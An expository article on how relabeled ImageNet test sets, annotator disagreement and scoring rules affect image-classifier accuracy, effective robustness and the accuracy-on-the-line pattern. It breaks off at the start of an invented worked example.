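# Changed labeling rules and annotator disagreement in test sets, and how they move models off the accuracy line

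## Labels, test sets and the line between old and new accuracy

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns the name of a class, such as "school bus" or "broccoli". Researchers measure how well it works on a test set of photographs that it did not see in training. Each photograph has a label, the answer that people have recorded as right. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the classifier's most confident answer matches the label. The standard test set for image classifiers is the 2012 version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) still describes top-1 accuracy on ImageNet as the most commonly reported metric in computer vision.

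ImageNet's 1,000 classes include both "laptop" and "notebook", each meaning the computer. The dataset's makers took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms, which defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". A classifier that answers "notebook" for a photograph labeled "laptop" is marked wrong. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to written class names, on the training photographs of both classes. It answered "notebook" for 44.6% of the photographs labeled "laptop" and "laptop" for only 35.8%. Some of the "notebook" answers are presumably the model's own mistakes, but a better model could probably avoid the rest only by learning which photographs the makers happened to file under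 each word.

The same problem arises with classes that nobody would confuse. One photograph that Kisel and colleagues reproduce is labeled "mouse" (the computer kind) but also shows objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. A model that answers "desk" gets no credit, even though the photograph shows one.

### How ImageNet got its labels

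*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the images were collected and labeled. For each class, ImageNet's makers queried several image search engines with the WordNet synonyms. They widened the search by adding words from the parent class (for "whippet" they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and by translating the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. Each worker saw a set of candidate photographs, the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and marked whether each photograph contained an object of that class, regardless of clutter or other objects in the scene.

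Several workers judged each photograph, which entered the dataset if a large enough majority said yes, and the threshold varied by class. The dataset's makers had at least ten workers vote on an initial sample from each class, then used the pattern of agreement to decide how much consensus to require for the remaining photographs. A good consensus might take five voters for Burmese cats but far fewer for cats in general.

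As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, the search query determined a photograph's proposed label before any worker saw it. Workers could only accept or reject that label, and they did not know what the other 999 classes were. If a search for "mouse" turned up the desk photograph, workers would confirm that it contained a mouse and it would be labeled "mouse", though they would presumably have confirmed "desk" just as readily if a search for "desk" had turned it up. Similar-looking classes cause a different problem. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and if a search for one breed returns a picture of another, a non-expert who sees only the one definition will probably accept it.

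Tsipras and colleagues examined 10,000 ImageNet photographs and found that 2,156 contained objects from more than one class. For 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the recorded label.

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found 5 wrong labels (99.7% correct). Volkov and colleagues re-annotated another 50,000 ImageNet photographs for a release named ReImageNet and judged about 12% of the labels incorrect. The difference probably comes from the standard of correctness rather than the photographs, since both sets came from a random split of one pool. A label can be judged correct if annotators check only whether the class is present, but incorrect if they compare neighboring classes under revised definitions.

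A label depends on both the photograph and the *label rule* (some authors write "labeling function"), which consists of the instructions, the class definitions, the annotators and the method of combining their votes. "Old labels" are made under the rule that also produced the training data, and "new labels" are made under a revised rule. Calling an old label an error means that a stated new rule rejects it.

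The old rule produced both the training data and the test data for ImageNet. The dataset has about 1.28 million training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs. The test labels are not public, so researchers usually use the validation set as the test set. Its photographs were collected with the same search-and-confirm strategy as the training photographs. If cluttered desks tend to be labeled "mouse" in training, the same will tend to be true in validation, and a model that learns this tendency will score higher. Models do learn such tendencies, as Tsipras and colleagues found on photographs with several objects, where models predicted the recorded label much more often than they would by choosing among the objects at random. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), who collected new validation labels called ReaL for *Are we done with ImageNet?*, also expect the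 training labels to have the same kinds of noise as the validation labels.

The training and validation sets do not match perfectly. The makers gathered the validation photographs up to three years after the training ones, and Kisel and colleagues found classes whose content had changed in that time. For example, the training photographs for "canoe" are mostly canoes, with some kayaks and other boats, while the validation photographs are all kayaks.

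### Three ways for test data to differ from training data

Canoes turning into kayaks and "laptop" turning into "notebook" are different kinds of change, and there is standard notation for telling them apart. Let x be an input, here a photograph, and y its label. Then p(x) describes how often each kind of photograph turns up, p(y) how often each label turns up, and p(y|x) the probability of each label given the photograph. The joint distribution of photographs and labels factors in two ways:

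p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, went through a literature in which authors used the same names for different things, and proposed these definitions:

- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The photographs are different, but any given photograph would get the same label as before.
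- **Label-proportion shift:** p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. There are more terriers and fewer buses, and each class looks as it did.
- **Concept shift:** p(y|x) changes and p(x) stays the same. The same photographs get different labels.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues call the second kind "prior probability shift". Many other authors call it "label shift", an unfortunate name because it sounds like a change in how people label. The term is also easy to use loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), for example, defines label shift in terms of p(y) but illustrates it with the arrival of a new class. Relabeling a fixed set of photographs is concept shift, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues list "changes to the definitions of the classes" among the older meanings of that term.

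In an invented example, two teams of annotators, working years apart, label the same 100 photographs of portable computers, 50 slim and 50 bulky. The first team tends to call slim machines notebooks and bulky ones laptops. The second team treats the two words as interchangeable and picks each one half the time.

| Photographs | First team: "notebook" / "laptop" | Second team: "notebook" / "laptop" |
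|---|---|---|
| 50 slim | 40 / 10 | 25 / 25 |
| 50 bulky | 10 / 40 | 25 / 25 |
| All 100 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

The photographs are identical, so p(x) is unchanged. Each word still covers half of them, so p(y) is unchanged too. Only p(y|x) is different, because the probability of "notebook" for a slim machine fell from 0.8 to 0.5. A classifier that answers "notebook" for slim machines and "laptop" for bulky ones therefore drops from 80% to 50% accuracy, even though its answers are the same. A classifier that always answers "notebook" scores 50% on both teams' labels.

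In a covariate shift, by contrast, the first team keeps its labeling habits, but 80 of the 100 machines are now slim. The first classifier still scores 80%. The second rises to 68% because it happens to be biased toward the word that is now more common.

Real test sets seldom change in only one respect. A new set with new photographs and new annotators can change both p(x) and p(y|x), a combination that Moreno-Torres and colleagues then considered impossible to solve. Outside ImageNet, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) present evidence in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that p(y|x) differs between collections of chest X-rays from different institutions.

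### The accuracy line

When a model moves from the test set it was built for to a different one, its accuracy usually falls. Classical theory has little to offer on how far. It bounds the gap between the two accuracies of a model f by some distance d between the two data distributions D and D′,

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

and inside that bound any pattern is possible. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found far more order than this. They trained many models on data from one distribution and scored each model on two test sets, one from the same distribution and one from another. Each model then became a point on a plot, with its accuracy on the original test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the second on the vertical axis. The whole study took in more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbor methods and random forests to large neural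 networks.

For many pairs of test sets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, the *accuracy line*. Miller and colleagues report the fit as R², the share of the variation in the second accuracy that the line accounts for. R² was 0.996 for 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs gathered later to match the original. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and its reproduction CIFAR-10.2, and 0.984 for satellite images from different years. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data (down to 1% of the full set) moved it along the same line.

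The fits are this tight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages must eventually run into the ceiling. Miller and colleagues therefore replaced each accuracy a with its probit, Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The probit of a is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability a. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. On this scale the step from 90% to 99% is more than twice as long as the step from 80% to 90%. The accuracy line is then

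Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + offset.

If a hypothetical line has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.4, a model with 90% accuracy on the old test set has a probit of 1.28 there. Subtracting 0.4 gives 0.88 on the new test set, which converts back to an accuracy of about 81%. A model with 80% accuracy on the old test set has a new probit of 0.44, or about 67% accuracy. Both models are exactly on the line, although the weaker one loses 13 points and the stronger one 9.

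Miller and colleagues also reported where the pattern fails. In Camelyon17, models classify whether a patch of tissue contains tumor and are tested on slides from an unseen hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the original data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's slides. When plain Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, pretrained models and models trained from scratch followed separate lines, with an R² of 0.881 for those pretrained on ImageNet and 0.536 for those trained from scratch. A different split of the wildlife data also gave a less regular trend.

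The line a model follows also depends on how it was trained. ImageNet models that Miller and colleagues applied to CIFAR-10 without further training followed a separate line, closer to the diagonal. Their formal conjecture is therefore only that, for particular pairs such as ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, models stay within one percentage point of the line if they learn only from the original training distribution, by minimizing average error on it.

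They also proved a version of the line for a toy problem in which linear classifiers distinguish two classes, each a cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift rescales the clouds and pushes their centers in a random direction. The probits of the two accuracies then fall near a straight line, with deviations that shrink like 1/√d. The proof requires the direction of the push to be independent of the classifier. If someone who knows the models picks the direction, the relationship can become highly non-linear.

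### Effective robustness

The line gives researchers a baseline. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already put it to this use, with the closely related logit scale in place of the probit. Their worry was that a model can do better on a second test set merely because it is better all round. So they defined the *effective robustness* of a model f as

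ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies on the original and the second test set, and β is the accuracy that the line predicts for the second from the first. They fitted the ImageNet line to 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special measures for robustness. A model on the line has ρ = 0.

Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the original set and 75% on the second, and model B scores 90% and 76%. The made-up line above predicts second-set scores of 67% for A and 81% for B. Effective robustness is therefore 75 − 67 = +8 points for A and 76 − 81 = −5 points for B, even though B is more accurate on both sets. Real high-accuracy models have smaller values. One trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of +2.1 points, and one trained on 300 million Google images had −0.23.

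A poor model can have positive effective robustness. Miller and colleagues note that anyone can get a model above the line by mixing a decent classifier with random guessing. Suppose the model with 90% and 81% accuracy instead guesses among 1,000 classes on a random half of the photographs. Its accuracies drop to about 45% and 41%. The illustrative line predicts only 30% for a model at 45%, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of +11 points. Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second number, *relative robustness*, which is the change in accuracy on the second test set that an intervention causes. Here it is 41 − 81 = −40 points.

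Comparing accuracy on old and new test sets assumes that a correct answer means the same thing on both. Taori and colleagues stated this assumption openly. They chose test sets that people had reviewed to include only correctly labeled images, and inferred that an ideal classifier should show no substantial gap between the two accuracies. Their results suggest what can happen when the assumption weakens. The fit was nearly perfect for ImageNet-V2 but fell to 0.83 on a set of video frames, which was small and whose categories they suspected did not match ImageNet's well. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that benchmarks have implicitly focused on covariate shift, and that earlier findings can fail when p(y|x), the distribution of labels for a given input, changes.

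Changing the labels does not necessarily break the linear relationship between old and new accuracy. Miller and colleagues mention earlier work in which accuracy on new multi-label annotations of ImageNet still rose linearly with accuracy on the old labels. But a revised labeling rule is not much like the random shift in the toy proof. The old rule was also used to label the training data, so the models have already learned its conventions, some more thoroughly than others, and a revision is meant to change those conventions. The accuracy line summarizes how models behave under a fixed labeling rule. If the rule changes, which models move off the line, in which direction, and does their distance from it still measure robustness?

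## Collecting new labels for an old test set

To find out which models move off the accuracy line, researchers first have to relabel the old test images. Several teams have relabeled ImageNet's validation set since 2020. They used different annotators, instructions and software, and arrived at different labels.

### What relabelers find

Many photographs have several valid labels. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) shows one labeled "picket fence". The fence is behind a groom, a gown, a suit and a bow tie, and ImageNet has a class for each of these.

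Some labels are plainly wrong. Beyer and colleagues show a school bus labeled "passenger car", which in ImageNet means a railway carriage, and a feather boa labeled "quill". Other mistakes take research to find. The annotators of ReImageNet, the 2026 relabeling by Volkov and colleagues, changed a snake's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after a reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

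Like "laptop" and "notebook", the ImageNet classes "missile" and "projectile, missile" are near-duplicates, as are "sunglass" and "sunglasses". WordNet distinguishes the last two by defining a sunglass as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire. Kisel and colleagues point out that this meaning was lost when ImageNet's makers collected photographs, and both classes now show eyewear.

One class can also contain another. Every "bathtub" is a "tub". "Tusker" means any animal with visible tusks, so it covers warthogs and many of the elephants pictured in the "African elephant" and "Indian elephant" classes.

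Some classes also have names that do not match their photographs. WordNet defines a "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the photographs in that class show striped house cats, small wild cats such as oncillas, and many tigers, which have their own class. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the class's training photographs, it classified 57.2% as "tabby", 23.8% as "tiger" and only 6.9% as "tiger cat".

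Finally, some photographs show nothing that ImageNet has a class for. Kisel and colleagues had an expert review the 50 validation photographs labeled "black-footed ferret", and only one showed that species. 80% showed a domestic ferret, which is not an ImageNet class.

A relabeler has to decide how to handle each of these cases, and those decisions become part of the new labeling rule. For example, two teams can agree on every detail of the same elephant but disagree on whether "tusker" is a correct label.

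### ReaL: candidates from models, votes from raters

Raters cannot keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a photograph, so they need a short list of candidate labels. Beyer and colleagues used image classifiers to generate these lists. They wanted raters to see competing labels side by side, since "passenger car" looks much less convincing next to "school bus", and they wanted the lists short enough for raters to answer carefully.

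The team began with 19 models that differed in architecture, training method and use of outside data. The candidate labels for each photograph always included its old label and each model's top answer. To catch second and third objects, the team also looked at each model's raw scores and probabilities for all 50 million pairs of a photograph and a class. They kept a pair if it was among a model's 150,000 highest scores or 150,000 highest probabilities, then dropped any pair that had come up only once.

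This gave about 13 candidates per photograph, which was too many. To shorten the lists, five computer vision experts labeled 256 photographs, and the team compared every possible subset of the 19 models (more than half a million) with the experts' answers. They measured *recall*, the share of right labels that make it onto the list, and *precision*, the share of labels on the list that are right. From the subsets with a recall above 97%, they chose the one with the highest precision. It had six models, a recall of 97.1% and a precision of 28.3%, about twice the precision of all 19 together. The average list shrank to 7.4 candidates.

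Beyer and colleagues kept the old label, without showing the photograph to anyone, for the 25,111 of 50,000 photographs where every model agreed with it. That left 24,889 photographs for people to label. The team split photographs with more than eight candidate labels into several tasks, using WordNet's hierarchy to divide the classes, which brought the total to 37,988 tasks. Five paid raters did each task. For each candidate, a rater answered "yes" if 95% sure the object was in the photograph, "no" if 95% sure it was not, and "maybe" otherwise.

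### Combining five raters' answers

Beyer and colleagues combined the five answers for each candidate into one decision using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method estimates how reliable each rater is and weights the votes accordingly, whereas a majority vote would count a careful rater and a careless one equally.

Suppose first that the raters' error rates are known. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a candidate label is right:

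odds after the votes = odds before the votes × ∏ⱼ P(answer of rater j | label right) / P(answer of rater j | label wrong)

In a made-up case, five raters judge whether "feather boa" is right for a photograph. Raters A and B say yes to 90% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones. Raters C, D and E are sloppier and say yes to 60% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones. About 30% of all candidates are right, so the odds before the votes are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Now A and B say yes, and C, D and E say no. Each yes from A or B multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Each no from the other three multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The result is

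0.43 × 9 × 9 × 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 10,

which is a probability of about 91% that the label is right. A majority vote would have rejected it, three to two.

In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance, and measuring them seems to require the right answers, which are what the raters are there to supply. Dawid and Skene's method gets both from the votes alone by going back and forth:

1. Take the share of yes votes for each candidate as a first guess at the probability that it is right.
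2. Treat these guesses as the truth and work out each rater's error rates, along with the overall share of right candidates. A candidate with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a right label and 0.2 of a wrong one.
3. Put those rates into the formula above to get a new probability for every candidate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If rater C says yes to 60% of the labels currently guessed to be right and 40% of those guessed to be wrong, C gets the rates in the example, and C's votes have little weight from then on. "Maybe" can be a third possible answer with its own rates.

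Beyer and colleagues checked the results against the experts' labels. Dawid and Skene's method did better than simple majority voting, which had a precision of 90.8% but a recall of 71.8%, so it missed more than a quarter of the labels the experts accepted.

The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If none of the five can tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, they may all say yes to the wrong breed, and the formula will then give that label a probability close to 1. Volkov and colleagues similarly object that majority voting reduces random errors but not the biases that annotators share.

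Beyer and colleagues anticipated problems with animals because the old animal labels draw indirectly on expert websites, where many of the photographs came from, and the raters lacked that expertise. So when the old label was an animal, the team added it as the vote of a sixth, virtual rater. This vote can decide the outcome. Suppose that, of five raters as sloppy as C, two say a photograph shows a certain breed of terrier and three say it doesn't. The formula gives the breed a probability of 22%. If the old label names that breed, and the method gives old labels as much weight as rater A's votes, the probability rises to 72%.

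Whether this is a good idea depends on the animal. Shankar and colleagues consider ImageNet's dog labels to be of high quality because they come from photo descriptions on Flickr, often written by the dog's owner. But when Luccioni and Rolnick, in *Bugs in the Data*, had ecologists examine all 13,450 validation photographs of wild animals, they found 12% of the labels wrong, and in some classes more than 90%. For those classes, the sixth vote probably helped preserve old mistakes.

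ReaL has 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. Beyer and colleagues left out the other 3,163 photographs because no candidate label got enough support. The old label is among the accepted ones for 90.0% of the remaining photographs.

### Expert review, and answers that no model had given

Shankar and colleagues used three members of their own team instead of paid raters. Over three months, the three reviewed the top predictions of 72 models on 20,000 validation photographs and 20,683 photographs from ImageNet-V2. They marked each of the 182,597 distinct predictions, between four and five per photograph, as correct or incorrect. If two classes were synonyms, or one contained the other, they accepted both.

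The team studied the class distinctions before reviewing, eventually wrote a 400-page labeling guide, and asked a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience about the hardest of the 118 dog classes. They still could not settle some distinctions. Entomologists disagree about whether tiger beetles are a kind of ground beetle, and a photograph of a shore may not show whether the water is a lake or the sea.

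The reviewers found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation photographs, and those photographs had 2.3 correct labels on average. The released labels, which the software library TensorFlow distributes, include a third category, "unclear", for answers on which the experts reached no consensus. The release also flags some photographs as "problematic" and advises users to skip them. These include drawings, heavily edited pictures and any photograph whose old label is wrong or unclear. Following this advice removes most of the old label errors from the test set rather than correcting them.

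A review like this covers only answers that some model has already given. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a better model, which made 676 apparent mistakes on the labels from Shankar and colleagues. In 221 of these cases, it gave an answer that no earlier model had given, so no reviewer had considered that answer and it counted as wrong by default.

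A panel of five reviewed all 221 answers. They discussed each case they disagreed on, then went with the majority, or "unclear" if they were tied. The discussion helped because sometimes only one panelist had noticed the decisive detail. In one photograph, the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found the same car model and license plate design. For 140 of the 221 answers, the panel decided that the model was right or that the recorded label was wrong.

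The panel then reviewed the remaining mistakes, including some that earlier reviewers had judged, and overturned more of them. Some of the earlier judgments conflicted with the labeling guide, which Shankar and colleagues had written only after their first review. In total, about 44% of the 676 mistakes no longer counted as mistakes. A second strong model then gave another 198 new answers, and the panel found that 92 of them were correct or involved a problematic photograph. This process has no obvious end point, and Vasudevan and colleagues recommend that maintainers of popular datasets revise their labels periodically and number the versions.

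ReaL has the same weakness, and its recall of 97.1% doesn't reflect it. The experts who labeled the 256 photographs worked from labels proposed by the 19 models, so an object that none of the models had named could not count as missing.

Wrong labels are even harder to catch when models repeat them. Models learn the old rule's mistakes from the training data, so their agreement with a wrong label looks like confirmation. ReaL kept 25,111 old labels because models agreed with them. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they also never reviewed photographs on which every model gave the same wrong answer as the label.

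### ReImageNet: trained annotators and changing guidelines

Volkov and colleagues recruited and trained seven annotators to look at all 50,000 photographs. The annotators were aged 16 to 50 and included dog enthusiasts and car buffs, but no specialists in the difficult animal classes. The team divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven per group, so that annotators would see easily confused classes together. They could not divide the 59 bird classes neatly, so they kept them in one group.

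Before labeling anything, an annotator looked through the photographs of each class in a group and wrote a working definition in a shared table. The definition described what the photographs showed, even where WordNet defined the class differently. For example, WordNet defines "ear, spike, capitulum" as spikes of grain, but nearly all the photographs in that class show corn. When a name and its photographs conflicted, Volkov and colleagues generally preferred to change the name and keep the photographs.

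The annotator then drew a box around each object and assigned it one or more classes. The software suggested up to five boxes from an object detector and showed OpenCLIP's 20 most likely classes with example photographs. Annotators could ignore these suggestions, mark an object as "not sure", or mark a photograph as containing no ImageNet class. The team occasionally gave several annotators the same photographs without telling them, and compared the results.

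Annotators picked either of two near-synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook", and the evaluation treats the two as equivalent. When one class contained another, they entered only the narrower one. An agaric is a kind of mushroom, for example, so they entered "agaric" and the software added "mushroom". They labeled parts and wholes separately, so an image of a keyboard usually also has the label "space bar".

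Volkov and colleagues expected to settle the guidelines in advance but could not. Annotators kept running into questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun, or whether an object in a mirror counts. The team revised class definitions and added markers for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects identifiable only from text in the photograph. By then, annotators had already labeled many photographs under the older guidelines.

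So the annotators began a second pass over the finished photographs, using the final guidelines and better suggestions, this time from multimodal language models. In an earlier case study by the same group, annotators reconsidered difficult photographs on which OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with them. In about half the cases, they changed their minds or added the model's answer to their own. The second pass was still under way when Volkov and colleagues published their results in August 2026, but they expected only minor changes.

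The roughly 12% of old labels that they judged wrong fall into three groups:

| What the annotators found | Photographs |
|---|---|
| One valid class, and it is not the old label | 2,763 |
| Several valid classes, none of them the old label | 1,387 |
| No ImageNet class at all | 1,886 |
| All wrong old labels | 6,036 |

In the set, 3.8% of the photographs have no valid class, and 33.3% (16,666) have more than one. About half of the photographs with more than one valid class have exactly two, but 970 have six or more.

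### Why the multi-label rates differ

ReImageNet's rate of 33.3% is well above the rates from four earlier relabelings of photographs in the same validation set, which range from 11.0% to 21.6%. Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) report in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* that nearly half of the photographs in ImageNet-V2 have at least two labels, the highest rate in the table below. The lowest rate comes from an audit by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), who asked crowd workers to review labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious.

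| Relabeling | Photographs | Who judged | Multi-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 that an algorithm flagged | crowd workers | 11.0% |
| ReaL | 50,000, of which raters saw 24,889 | five paid raters per task | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | three expert reviewers | 18.2% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | several annotators per photograph | 21.6% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | seven trained annotators | 33.3% |
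| Anzaku and colleagues | 10,000 from ImageNet-V2 | two annotators each, then a third for most | 47.9% |

The percentages differ partly because they have different denominators. ReaL's 14.9% is a share of all 50,000 photographs, but half of them kept a single old label because no rater looked at them. Beyer and colleagues put the rate at about 29% among the photographs they re-annotated, which is much closer to ReImageNet's rate. The 11.0% applies only to photographs with suspicious labels, which are not a fair sample.

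The treatment of related classes also affects which images count as multi-label. A photograph of one pair of sunglasses can have two labels in ReaL, "sunglass" and "sunglasses", but has only one under ReImageNet's guidelines. A photograph of a single agaric has two labels in ReImageNet, because ReImageNet automatically adds "mushroom".

But the biggest reason for ReImageNet's high rate is probably the size of the objects. Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to label every visible object. In a photograph of a hot-air balloon, this included a minivan far below and the minivan's wheels. Such objects may span only a few dozen pixels, and a person can recognize them only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team therefore switched to objects that stand out on first viewing, and annotators had to label at least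 everything a person notices within five seconds. They still attribute the 33.3% to the original, exhaustive approach, so the published labels seem to mix the two policies.

ImageNet-V2 shows how much the labeling procedure alone can change the share of photographs with multiple labels. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier study that estimated this share from 1,000-image samples, at 30.0% for ImageNet and 34.4% for ImageNet-V2. If that is right, the difference between the two sets of photographs accounts for only a few points, and most of the increase to 47.9% comes from how people labeled them. Anzaku and colleagues offered annotators 20 candidate labels per photograph, compared with an average of 7.4 in ReaL. A more experienced annotator then reviewed the 6,425 photographs, out of 10,000, for which the first two annotators had disagreed or their labels did not include the old one. Every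 label that the first two had selected was already ticked.

### Suggestions and species

A pre-ticked box stays ticked unless somebody objects. This is an extreme form of a problem that all of these projects share, because they all show annotators a model's predictions. These suggestions help annotators notice things, but a plausible suggestion can also lead them to accept a label they would not have chosen on their own.

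Volkov and colleagues hid which model each suggestion came from and made all suggestions optional, but they still list nudging as a limitation. Annotators rejected about half of GPT-4o's answers, so they were not simply going along with the model. The answers they accepted could correct real oversights, or could include cases where the suggestions wore them down. Telling these apart would require a second group of annotators who never saw the suggestions. This matters for evaluation because labels that lean toward one model's habits will favor that model and others like it.

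Suggested labels probably influence annotators most on the subjects they know least about, which in ImageNet are animals. In a follow-up study, Beyer and colleagues showed raters the remaining mistakes of various models and asked whether they really were mistakes. ReaL had removed more than half of the cases in which the old label was wrong. For closely related species, however, raters often could not decide, and the new labels seemed about as good as the old ones.

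The expert who relabeled the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues found that the old label was correct for 68% of the photographs in "mink", 44% in "weasel", 32% in "polecat" and 2% in "black-footed ferret". Even the expert could not identify 30% of the minks, because the photograph was too poor or didn't show the distinguishing features. In American English, "weasel" can also mean the whole family, and in that sense it is a correct label for a photograph of a mink.

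Adding more non-expert annotators does not help much. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a single expert's label on such fine distinctions was better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels. Their own annotators relied on iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified wildlife photographs. This is presumably better than a one-line definition and a link to Wikipedia, but Volkov and colleagues warn that it may not fully capture the differences between species.

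### What counts as an error

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReaL and ReImageNet on the 48,912 validation photographs for which ReImageNet's annotators had reached a firm decision. An old label counts as wrong here if it is not among the accepted classes, or if there are no accepted classes. The two relabelings agree on whether the old label is right for 86% of the photographs:

| | Right under ReImageNet | Wrong under ReImageNet |
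|---|---|---|
| **Right under ReaL** | 39,054 | 2,402 |
| **Wrong under ReaL** | 4,448 | 3,008 |

This is less agreement than it sounds, because most old labels are fine. Two relabelings that rejected 11% and 15% of them at random would agree on 77% of the photographs. Of the 9,858 old labels that are wrong under at least one relabeling, only 31% are wrong under both.

Some of the disagreement arises because ReaL's raters accepted no candidate label for 6% of the photographs. Guo counts all of these photographs as mislabeled, and gives this as the main reason ReaL rejects more labels than ReImageNet. But a photograph can also end up without a label because the raters were unsure, and Beyer and colleagues leave unlabeled photographs out.

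Older relabelings did not agree well either. Kisel and colleagues gathered the published corrections in 2024 and found that 57.2% of the validation photographs had been reviewed by more than one study. Only 33% of all the validation photographs had identical labels in every study that reviewed them.

The claim that 12% of ImageNet's labels are wrong means that for 12% of the photographs, the old label is not among the classes that seven annotators assigned, using definitions they had largely written themselves. Different definitions can change whether almost all the labels in a class count as errors. For example, WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, which would make practically every label in that class wrong, but the photographs show sunglasses, and practically every label is correct if the class is defined that way.

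Some labels are still wrong under any defensible rule, such as "railway carriage" for a school bus. The 3,008 labels that are wrong under both relabelings are the safest to call errors, although both groups of annotators saw suggestions from image models and so were not fully independent. Calling any of the other 6,850 an error means little without naming the relabeling. A finding that depends on them needs to be checked under both sets of labels, as Guo does.

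## Choosing how to score predictions against the new labels

A model's accuracy under new labels also depends on whether the scorer counts near-synonyms as the same answer, how they handle photographs that have no valid class, and whether they still accept the old label. These decisions can change a score by several points and can change which of two models scores higher.

### Four formulas

Let pᵢ be a model's most confident answer for photograph i, yᵢ the old label, and Lᵢ the set of labels that the new rule accepts. Let 1(…) equal 1 if the statement in parentheses is true and 0 if it is false. Top-1 accuracy over n photographs is then

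top-1 accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1(pᵢ = yᵢ).

Beyer and colleagues replaced the single label with the set:

ReaL accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ 1(pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ).

The sum here covers only the m photographs with at least one accepted label.

ReImageNet's formula also accepts near-synonyms. For this, Volkov and colleagues extend each set Lᵢ to a larger set Lᵢ⁺, which also contains every class equivalent to one already in Lᵢ:

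ReImageNet accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ 1(pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ⁺).

For the expert labels by Shankar and colleagues, the dataset page from TensorFlow recommends an average over classes. After dropping the problematic photographs, users group the rest by old label and work out the accuracy within each class c:

accuracy in class c = (1/n_c) Σᵢ 1(pᵢ ∈ Lᵢ ∪ Uᵢ), over the n_c remaining photographs with yᵢ = c.

Uᵢ contains the labels that the experts marked "unclear", which count as correct. The final score is the plain average of the 1,000 class accuracies. The sample started with 20 photographs per class, but some classes contain far more problematic photographs than others, and averaging by class gives every class equal weight. However, a single photograph can then matter a lot. If a class loses 15 of its 20 photographs, each of the remaining five counts four times as much as a photograph in a class that kept all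 20.

When two labels are equivalent, a prediction of either can be accepted for the other, but when one class contains another, only the broader label can be accepted in place of the narrower one. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) accept "tusker" for a photograph labeled "African elephant" but not the reverse, since a photograph labeled "tusker" may show a boar.

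### Five photographs and two models

In this invented example, Model 1 has learned the old labels well, and Model 2 mostly names what is in the picture.

| Photograph | Old label | New labels | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
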